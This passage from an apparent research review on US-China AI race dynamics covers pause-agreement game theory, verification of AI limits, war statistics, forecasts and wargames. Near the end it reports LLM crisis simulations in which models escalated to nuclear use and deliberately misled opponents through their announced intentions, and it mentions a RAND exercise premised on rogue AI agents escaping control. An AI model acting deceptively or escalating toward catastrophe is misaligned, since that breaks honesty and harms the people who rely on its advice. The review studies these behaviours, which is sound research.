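Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power from the first day and reaches the frozen frontier sooner. Someone who tracked only the two countries' capabilities would see no change, because the gap between them stays the same.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, to each state | Gain from the agreement |
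|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| **6** | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| **12** | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| **18** | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| **24** | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Even before then, the agreement isn't guaranteed, because racing remains an equilibrium if each country expects the other to race.

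Gan also varies the assumptions, usually one at a time:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **A state needs one month to restart** | 14.8 |
| **A state needs two months to restart** | 10.9 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never holds |
| **Both states do the same safety research** | 25.5 |
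| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **A full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, not 18** | 19.1 |
| **The window for catching a cheating leader shrinks too** | 12.4 |
| **The leader expects 55% of control in a race, not 50%** | 10.8 |

At half the monitoring cost, the game stops applying in month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, because from then on the pause would end before a secret programme could catch up. The agreement does not break down in that month.

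The estimated benefit of matched safety research depends on whether Gan applies the simulated cut in risk to the game as a proportion or in percentage points. In the simulation, matching the follower's safety research to the leader's cuts the risk of a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, or by about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk assumed in the game, which lowers that risk by 3.2 percentage points and extends the agreement by more than six months. Each percentage point of reduction adds about two months, so applying the simulated cut of 0.7 points instead would extend the agreement by only about a month and a half.

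### Which numbers are results

Gan assumed the 12-month catch-up time and used the model to find how quickly it falls as compute grows. In *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post, the AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months and guessed that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Gan chose the rate of diffusion to reproduce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time.

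The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from the same post, which offers both "for the sake of example". Gan used them in the model of competing labs and here applies them to a single country at full speed. Gan also takes from the post the judgment that strict safety rules could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 40 percent, and uses it to set how quickly safety research works. None of these numbers was measured, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

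The game also assumes lower risks than the simulation. With the simulation's figures, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A leader that discovered a breach would then hesitate to restart. Its half of control would be worth 2 but have only a 20 percent chance of surviving, so its expected value would be 0.4, while development would subtract a further 0.6 from the leader's payoff. The follower could cheat knowing that the leader would not respond. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the leader's threat to restart credible, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive, so the agreement can hold only between those dates.

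If takeoff is less dangerous, with a 25 percent risk for one country at full speed, the leader would be willing to restart from the beginning. However, each side then gains less by pausing, and the agreement can hold only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 at half the monitoring cost, both well short of 18.9 months. The 18.9-month figure depends on a middle case in which a race is dangerous enough to make a pause attractive but not so dangerous that nobody would resume it.

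It also depends on what a successful breach achieves. Gan treats the agreement as lost once the follower passes the frozen frontier. But in the simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause still loses the race. Once it is ahead, it can no longer copy the leader and its own research is slow, so the leader, which restarts on schedule, finishes first, in month 39.6. Overtaking matters only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for example to sabotage the leader's programme or gain a military advantage.

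### How fast compute would grow

By month 18.9, computing power has grown about ninefold and research capacity has tripled. These figures assume that a country's total installed computing power doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. Gan does not estimate this rate from data.

Plan A assumes much slower growth during its pause. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the compute stock under Plan A grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year from 2034 to 2040. At that rate, ninefold growth would take between three and ten years, so an agreement could last well beyond month 18.9 and might hold for all five years of the planned pause. These conversions are rough because slower growth would also change the rest of the calibration.

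Most of Plan A's compute growth comes earlier. Forethought calculates that the stock of compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and about another hundredfold by 2040 while the agreement holds back software, and calls this stock "dry tinder". The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes takeoff five times faster, compared with about three times faster in Gan's model. On the first estimate, a takeoff that would have lasted a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about a day if it collapsed in 2040, which would leave inspectors days rather than months to find a breach.

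Plan A's answer is a form of the sabotage threat described earlier, with each country placing its data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy the other's data centres, because it would lose its own too. It suggests limiting compute and letting software advance slowly instead. A participant in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* argues the opposite, because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects.

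Plan A would also narrow the gap between the two countries. Forethought reports that China's compute would rise from a tenth of the American total to more than half by 2040, and published research would remove much of the American lead in algorithms. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind with half the leader's compute, and relies only on its own research, catches up in 6.0 months. This is already shorter than the critical window, so no agreement could begin at the baseline monitoring cost. With equal compute, the follower catches up in 4.4 months, although an agreement could still begin if monitoring cost half as much.

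### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan measures the cost of monitoring in resources. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, assume that this cost is negligible and focus on what inspectors might learn. In their model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. Monitoring has to be intrusive enough to deter secret arming, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces. For example, if deterrence required at least a 60 percent chance of detection, but inspections endangered the inspected state once that chance rose above 50 percent, no level of monitoring would be both effective and safe.

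Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring exposed no secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond. Perfect monitoring would then leave neither side militarily worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race. In Gan's model, by contrast, a short window can rule out an agreement because monitoring is expensive.

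The paper tests the argument on three periods of history. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful limits covered large warships, which states could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

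Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone", which suggests that it is a hard case. Coe and Vaynman also expect that limits on a capability will need more intrusive inspection when it is small or quick to deploy, and that inspection will be riskier when the same sites hold other secrets. A data centre may hold commercial models, customers' data and military work.

Suppose we changed Gan's game so that the secrets exposed by each unit of monitoring were worth half as much to a state as the monitoring costs. The critical window would rise from 6.9 to 10.3 months, and the agreement could hold only until just before month 6. If the secrets were worth as much as the monitoring costs, the agreement could never begin. The problem may be even worse than this, because a state that learned enough from inspections might prefer to attack.

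### What inspectors could detect

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, considers verification potentially workable even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Verification proposals usually start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI requires it. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), write that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres.

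Checking what the chips are doing is harder. One proposal is to tap the network connections between them and compare a sample of the traffic with what the operator has declared. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on random sampling to keep the burden low. But Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists unsolved problems, including whether the optical signal would need amplifying after a tap splits it and whether manufacturers could produce suitable hardware in time. Cankaya calls for demonstrations and pilots, which suggests the technology is not ready for a treaty.

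Inspectors would also have to find undeclared chips. In Gan's main example, the follower does its own research with the equivalent of only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute and copies the rest. A hidden stock that small might therefore be enough for a similar programme.

Research on algorithms is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or their equivalent, for about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all computer clusters that small. But many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a large one, so a covert project would probably have to expose itself eventually by running larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

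Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, resident auditors and automated code reviews. Some are not ready to use. Whistleblowers and interviews work best while people do the research, and probably no more than tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. If AI systems took over the work, they would be easier to copy and harder to find, but monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal objections.

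Governments would also have to decide how a member could leave openly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice so that members can resume work before an outsider overtakes them. The period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If the same notice applied after a breach, it would act as a four-month delay in Gan's model. The follower's catch-up time would then have to be at least 10.9 months, and the agreement could hold only until about month 4. A treaty would therefore need a faster way to respond to cheating than its ordinary withdrawal rules.

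## Historical conflict data and forecasts of war

Nobody has observed a race to AGI or an agreement to pause one, but researchers have two centuries of records of wars. Those records should at least help estimate how often great powers fight and whether arms races and shifts in power make war more likely.

The main source of historical conflict data is the Correlates of War project, which lists wars between states since 1816 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. It also records militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another, and scores each state's power. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden includes civil wars and counts any conflict that causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year. But its main series begins in 1946, after the Second World War, the last undisputed war between great powers.

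### How often great powers fight

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses the 95 wars that the Correlates of War lists between 1823 and 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the dates are consistent with a constant annual risk. The sizes of the larger wars follow a power law with an exponent of 1.53, so about 30 percent of the wars above a given death toll in this range are at least ten times that deadly. If these patterns hold, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 percent per century.

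No great powers have fought each other directly since 1945, or since 1953 if the Korean War counts. Such wars may have become less likely, or this could be luck. Clauset counts ten wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths that began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. Yet when he simulated history with a constant risk of war, 62 percent of the simulations contained a period at least as long and as quiet as 1940 to 2003. The recent pattern would have to continue for about a century after 2003 before a standard test could distinguish it from chance.

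Other methods do find a change. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) finds that the statistical pattern of battle deaths shifted around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and also around the 1830s and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis in which 1950 is the most likely date, though 1939 and 1965 are also plausible. According to the Mershon Center, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found fewer new conflicts after the Cold War but no downward trend in war over 200 years. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Clauset accepts that his test could miss a moderate change.

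The risk may also vary without any lasting change in the international system. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) finds that the gaps between conflicts follow a power law. Under a power law, the risk of a new conflict falls the longer two states have been at peace, so a constant annual rate would overstate the risk between states that have not fought for decades.

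*Great Power Conflict*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the rate of great power wars at about two per century over the past 500 years, or 2 percent a year. Because that is only about ten wars, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 3.7 percent a year, even if the risk had never changed. This range implies a 21 to 59 percent chance of a great power war in the next 24 years.

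The guide's author has also calculated how far the long peace should change this estimate. If the risk was still 2 percent a year after 1945, the chance of 77 years without a great power war was 21 percent. If it had fallen to about 0.4 percent, the figure the author's results imply, the chance was 73 percent. Someone who was initially 65 percent confident in the higher risk should therefore be 35 percent confident in it, and should put the probability of a great power war in the next 77 years at 45 percent. Starting at 40 percent confidence lowers that probability to 35 percent, and starting at 80 percent raises it to 55 percent.

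If the 45 percent risk is spread evenly over time, the chance of war by 2050 is 22 percent. The author's overall estimate is higher, about one in three, and the guide gives 10 to 50 percent as a reasonable range for the coming decades.

### Arms races and war

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, began a long statistical dispute about whether arms races lead to war. He used changes in military spending to identify arms races between major powers, and found that disputes became wars far more often when the powers involved were in an arms race. Paul Diehl objected in 1983 that nobody could reproduce Wallace's index and that most of Wallace's evidence came from splitting the world wars into many separate cases. Diehl's own count showed no clear relationship between arms races and war.

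In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried to settle the matter by pairing different measures of arms races with different sets of disputes. She found a positive relationship in every pairing, and removing the contested cases from the world wars made little difference. The table gives one of her results and a count from newer data on confrontations between established rivals.

| Study | Became wars, with an arms race | Became wars, without one |
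|---|---|---|
| **Wallace, 1979** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl, 1983** | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample, 1997** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| **Newer data on rivals** | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Of the 53 arms-race disputes in Sample's row, 14 became wars. If arms races made no difference, about 6 would have. Chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 10,000. The last two rows both suggest that a dispute is roughly three times as likely to become a war if an arms race came first. Even so, about three-quarters of the disputes with an arms race did not become wars.

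The relationship between arms races and war may not be causal. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to establish whether it was direct, indirect or spurious. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 disputes are between bitter rivals, and that half of these disputes involve an arms race and 30 percent lead to war. Of the other 800, 5 percent involve an arms race and 5 percent lead to war. In both groups, war is equally likely with or without an arms race. War would then follow 23 percent of all disputes with an arms race and 8 percent of those without, almost exactly as in the newer data, even though arming had no effect.

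The newer data include only rivals, which reduces this problem, but some rivals are more hostile than others. Ioannis Nioutsikos, in the journal *All Azimuth*, considers rivalry too crude a proxy for the motives that turn two military build-ups into an arms race. These studies also start from disputes that have already begun, so the table omits any case in which an arms race deterred a state from starting one.

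An AI race might not appear in such data either, because Wallace's index depends on military spending and private companies pay for much of frontier AI development.

### Shifts in power

Statistical studies of power shifts mostly test power transition theory, which predicts a danger of war when a dissatisfied challenger reaches about 80 percent of the leading state's power. China reached that level in 2017, by one measure based on World Bank data. In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison counted 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 of them ended in war.

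Twelve of the 16 power transitions on Allison's list (75 percent) ended in war, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 93 percent. The list also has no comparison group of great powers whose relative strength was stable, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a transition adds to the risk of war. Both of the cases from after 1945 ended without war.

Sobek and Wells argue that the theory's logic applies to any two states, and test it on all pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. Such a dataset can contain more than half a million observations. But great powers account for few of them, so a result could come mainly from small neighbouring states with no nuclear weapons and little influence on the rest of the world.

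The 80 percent threshold is also hard to justify. In Powell's model, a state that expects to fall from dominance to a narrow lead may have as much reason to fight as one about to lose its lead.

### Why the results do not carry over to AI

Most of the wars in these studies involved no nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers have fought each other since 1945, as India and Pakistan did in 1999, but on a small scale. If only the nuclear age is relevant to the United States and China, the record is 81 years without a great power war, provided the Korean War is not counted as one. That record is compatible with any annual risk from almost zero to about 3.6 percent.

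None of the statistical studies described above includes a measure of AI, and their data end in 2014 or earlier. Even with newer data, a regression could not estimate the effect of AI capability on great power war, because no such war has occurred in the period when AI capability varied. Researchers could instead study more frequent events, such as militarised disputes or dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft. They would still have to separate the effect of AI from that of rivalry, since hostile states are also the most likely to invest in military AI. They also could not check their results against a past case of AGI, because there has been none.

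There is also no agreed measure of a country's AI capability. The Correlates of War index of national power combines total and urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, and military personnel and spending. A country could double its AI capability and its score would change only through the extra electricity it used.

*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) measures a country's position in AI by its share of the most cited AI research papers. China's share was about 24 percent in 2021, and forecasters expected 30 percent by 2027. But this share leaves out secret work and does not show whether an army can use the results. The discussion of Plan A instead uses a country's stock of compute or its lead in months. To apply an 80 percent threshold to a lead in months, a researcher would have to assume how much military power a month of AI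 progress provides.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

When data are this scarce, analysts can multiply factors that they have judged separately, as in the two formulas that Kempkey and colleagues use for smaller wars. The first follows individual wars:

risk = rate of smaller wars × rate of great power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

The second multiplies the destabilising effect of smaller wars by the rate of great power crises and the rate at which crises become war. A destabilising effect of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference. Kempkey and colleagues assess only the destabilising effect and take the two rates as given.

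| How smaller wars could lead to great power war | Their judgment |
|---|---|
| **They draw in great powers on opposite sides** | Somewhat likely to raise the risk |
| **They weaken trust, alliances and norms** | Likely to become more destabilising |
| **They serve as testing grounds for military AI** | Likely to speed up the arms race, but the effect on war depends partly on whether the technology favours attack or defence |

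The Cold War was dangerous even though the superpowers never went to war with each other. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. In a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed to defend an ally, the commitment failed to prevent escalation 41 percent of the time. But the absence of a superpower war is weak evidence of the exact risk. If there were 50 proxy wars and none escalated, the chance of escalation in each could still have been as high as 6 percent.

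Suppose that 60 smaller wars are under way each year, great powers take opposite sides in 10 percent of them, and 5 percent of those start to escalate into a direct confrontation. If attempts to calm the confrontation fail 5 percent of the time, the first formula gives 0.015 great power wars a year, or about one every 67 years. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 in either direction. The true rate could then be anywhere from about one war every 5,400 years to more than one a year.

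The errors might partly cancel, but less than independent errors would, because the factors share causes. The spread of military AI could increase great power involvement, speed up escalation and make crises harder to calm, so someone who underestimated its importance would set all three factors too low. If the errors were independent and each was typically a factor of 3, the typical error in the product would be about a factor of 9. With shared causes, it could be larger.

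Kempkey and colleagues do not model interactions between the pathways. They acknowledge that this omission could understate the total risk if the pathways reinforce each other, or count the same risk twice if they have a common cause. Factors within a formula can interact too. States often use proxies so that they can deny involvement, which helps keep a conflict limited. AI that made covert support easier might double the rate of involvement and halve the rate of escalation, leaving the risk unchanged.

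The paper examines whether smaller wars are within a factor of ten of great power conflict as a source of catastrophic risk. It finds little support for a larger gap when the risk comes through either escalation to great power war or terrorism, but it deliberately does not estimate the risk from great power conflict. Without estimates of both risks, it can support the case for more research but cannot show that the gap is smaller than a factor of ten.

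### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can combine historical rates with recent events and their own views about AI. Many public forecasts come from Metaculus, an online platform that scores its users on accuracy. In November 2025, the forecast for the Metaculus question *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021) was 15 percent. The 80,000 Hours guide reported a similar forecast of 17 percent in June 2023.

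| Metaculus question | Date of forecast | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US-China war before 2027** | November 2025 | 2.5% | 294 |
| **US-China war before 2035** | November 2025 | 15% | 575 |
| **US-China war before 2050** | November 2025 | 15% | 60 |
| **At least 100 deaths in US-China conflict before 2050** | Early 2025 | 44.5% | 79 |

Different people probably answered the questions in the second and third rows. Otherwise, if both questions use the same definition of war, the two forecasts together imply no risk between 2035 and 2050. The definition matters even more than who answered, since the forecast for the Metaculus question about 100 deaths is about three times as high as the one for war before 2050.

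The forecasts most relevant to AI are about the world five years after AGI arrives. In October 2025 Metaculus (2024) gave a 30 percent chance that AGI would have undermined nuclear deterrence by then, which suggests that many forecasters are less confident than Fearon. Metaculus' forecast for *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* fell from 10 percent among 36 forecasters in 2024 to 8 percent among 60 in October 2025.

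The 8 percent forecast suggests that AGI makes war more likely only if it is higher than a forecast for the same period that does not depend on AGI. In March 2023, Metaculus users put the chance of a third world war before 2050 at 20 percent, or about 8 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly. The median date for AGI on Metaculus in 2026 was November 2030, so five years after AGI would be about ten years after the October 2025 forecast. If the question behind the 8 percent figure also counts a war that starts before AGI, the forecasters seem to expect AGI to make almost no difference. If it counts only the five years after AGI, they expect roughly twice the usual risk. The comparison is rough because the two questions may define a world war differently.

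A better method is to ask the same forecasters for the chance of war if an event happens and if it does not. Metaculus' *US-China war before 2035?* does this for an American sea-launched cruise missile. The forecast is 10 percent if the United States has the missile by 2030 and 4 percent if it does not. A similar pair of questions about AGI would be more informative than the forecasts above, although six respondents would be too few. The answers would still not isolate the effect of AGI, because governments might develop it faster if relations were already bad, just as the United States might deploy the missile because it expected a war.

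Forecasts about secret programmes are also hard to interpret because they can depend on whether the programme becomes public. In September 2022, Wehsener and colleagues reported estimates from a team of Metaculus's most accurate forecasters. The team gave a 20 percent chance that the United States would use neural networks as an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that the public would learn of it by 2038. The figure for China was 15 percent. One forecaster thought China more likely to use them this way, at 70 percent against 60 percent for the United States, but gave only a 15 percent chance that China's use would become public, against 35 percent for American use. The forecaster's combined estimate was therefore lower for China, at about 11 percent, than for the United States, at about 21 percent. The same team gave a 19 percent chance of a US-China military incident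 at sea or in the air before 2028 with military casualties.

Surveys of experts tend to sound more alarming. For *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), the Atlantic Council asked 447 strategists and forecasters about the next ten years. Seventy percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50 percent two years earlier, and more than 40 percent expected another world war. But these are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If 40 percent of respondents thought a world war was 60 percent likely and the rest thought it was 5 percent likely, the average probability would be 27 percent.

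A war could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites odds from the prediction market Manifold of 22 percent for an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. American officials have been less worried. In October 2026 the Ukrainian news site iPress reported that US intelligence considered a Chinese attack before 2028 unlikely, and Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026) quoted the diplomat Michael DeSombre as saying that investors were overestimating the danger. If such a war came before AGI, it would affect the AI race rather than result from it.

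Good forecasters' accuracy on other questions offers only indirect support for their forecasts of great power war. If 2035 arrives without a US-China war, that outcome will favour a 5 percent forecast over a 30 percent forecast by only about 1.4 to 1. Nobody can score the forecasts about the world after AGI until five years after AGI arrives.

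## Wargames with people and crisis simulations with language models

Forecasters have no past AGI race to learn from, but researchers can invent a crisis and watch how players respond. In a wargame, people play governments or commanders and choose moves as a scenario unfolds, while umpires or written rules determine what happens next. Researchers now also give these roles to language models, which can play far more games than people can.

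### What a wargame can show

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes games that train players from games that answer a question. Some of the second kind explore an unfamiliar problem, such as a crisis over Taiwan. Others are designed for repeated play, so that researchers can compare the results.

In most models of the AI race, states can only hurry or hold back, because the modeller gave them no other options. A player in a wargame could propose a blockade of chip shipments or a secret offer to share technology, and the other side would have to respond. Wargames can therefore reveal choices and interactions that a formal model leaves out.

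Wargames cannot show how likely players' choices are in a real crisis, partly because the designers decide what crisis the players face. Ba's Maze, a wargame at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, simulated a nuclear crisis between the United States and China, partly to learn how each side would react to the other's use of AI in strategic decisions. The organisers steered the Chinese side towards escalation, and in the last move China killed 5,000 American sailors with a nuclear torpedo. Because the organisers had planned the attack, it is not evidence of how likely a real one is. The American team's reaction is more informative. William & Mary reports that the team was highly risk-averse about raising the military alert level.

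Another obstacle is the number of games needed. Suppose players attack a rival's AI programme in 40 percent of games when they expect AGI soon and in 20 percent when they expect it late. Researchers would need about 80 games of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which would take three years at one game a week. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that small numbers of runs with uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming. Players differ in background and mood, and games encourage them to act when a real government might do nothing.

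### Games about the AI race

RAND has built a game called Breakwater to study the kind of preventive attack that Burdette and Demelash analysed in words. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the United States or China might attack parts of the other's AI industry to secure its own lead or to stop its rival from reaching AGI first. The attacker might use military force, cyberattacks or other means beyond normal peacetime statecraft. The game is meant to show when competitors would attack, how their beliefs about the pace of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable.

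Researchers use bargaining models to work out when a state should attack because it expects power to shift. Breakwater is a way to study what people do when they expect such a shift. Researchers could also use it to test Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. RAND presents its lessons from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. These can help researchers decide what to test next, but they are not estimates of how often states would attack.

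RAND's *Infinite Potential* summarises four runs of an exercise on loss of control of AI. Participants played the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND then compiled the issues, plans and capabilities that the groups had in common. Four runs are too few to show that a response is rare. Even if no group had proposed asking China for help, the true share of groups that would do so could still be as high as 53 percent. The exercise also starts after the AI has escaped control, so it cannot show whether rivalry between states makes an escape more likely.

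### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results: most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some started arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Those models are long out of date, and the study now matters mainly because later researchers built on it.

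In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the players led two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army.

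In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action could differ from the announcement, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The models chose from 30 actions:

- eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender
- a return to the positions held before the crisis
- 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps
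- ten nuclear steps, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to an all-out attack

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Sixteen games escalated to threats to destroy cities.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Win rate, no deadline | Win rate, with deadline | Actions that matched announcements |
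|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% | 100% | 33% | 72% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 0% | 75% | 75% |

All-out nuclear attack was rare. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident turned a less extreme choice into the maximum one. Payne included these accidents to represent technical failures and unauthorised actions, and they occurred in 86 percent of games. The software imposed them at random, but Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, describes them as models choosing actions that went beyond their own reasoning.

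GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six appearances in games without one (its game against itself counts as two). In one game with a deadline, it was fairly restrained for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on the 19th, when its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, had predicted a conventional attack. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

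The models also used their announcements to mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes reasoning in which Claude planned to exploit its opponent's expectation of restraint.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats or strikes, and after 18 percent of those that involved tactical nuclear use or worse. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

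### How much the rules explain

The rules of the game account for some of this behaviour. Territory goes to the side that chooses the more escalatory action, so conceding usually means losing territory. A threat to destroy cities counts for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side has used a nuclear weapon, which makes the first use more valuable. The models did not see the numerical score of each action, but they could see how territory changed after every turn.

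Mutual destruction ends the game only if both sides choose all-out war in the same turn. Otherwise, a side that gains enough territory from a nuclear strike wins immediately, and a strike on the last turn leaves no time for retaliation. A known last round therefore undermines restraint, as it did in the repeated RAND game. Suppose victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, and a player about to lose has a 30 percent chance of winning with a last-turn nuclear strike. The strike is worth 0.3, so the player should launch it. If the strike also carried a 50 percent chance of retaliation, valued at −10, it would be worth −4.7.

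Some of the prompts also encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario, both sides read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. A player that believes this has good reason to strike, as in Root's game with preemptive strikes.

League and Dawson varied the instructions in their simulation, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war and carried out no demonstrations. Nuclear use began only when that side was also explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

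This suggests that the objective matters more than the weapons, but each version was run only a few times. The players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, which may be another reason they escalated less than the players in Payne's games.

A larger study found much less nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, varying details such as which country the model advised, and collected about 380,000 answers. The scenarios covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as crises. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers, including GPT-5.2, which had used nuclear weapons in all its games with deadlines. Nuclear threats were much more common, making up 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

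The two sets of results are closer than they look, because Payne's experiment counts games with nuclear use, while the other result counts single decisions. An average game in Payne's experiment contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of resulting in nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include at least one use. Reaching 95 percent would require a chance of about 9 percent per decision. The remaining difference could come from the scoring, the scenarios or each side's moves provoking the other, which single questions cannot capture.

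### As evidence about AI advisers

Researchers can use these experiments to find out how AI would behave if governments asked it for advice in a crisis. For this purpose, a model doesn't need to behave like a person. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but defence ministries are already exploring how AI could support people who make decisions in a crisis.

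The advice of a language model advising a real government would also depend on its prompt, so it is useful to know that small changes matter. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and in the crisis scenarios all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A government that asked the same question again could therefore get different advice.

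The recommendations also varied with the country being advised. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different forces and doctrines rather than bias. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

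League and Dawson report that Panda and Reddie attribute escalation partly to training data full of writing about deterrence and coercion. Even if they are right, the results still apply to AI advisers, which would have learned from the same data. But the remedy depends on the cause, since developers may have to change the model if training data are responsible, while officials could reduce the danger by changing the objective they give the model if that is responsible.

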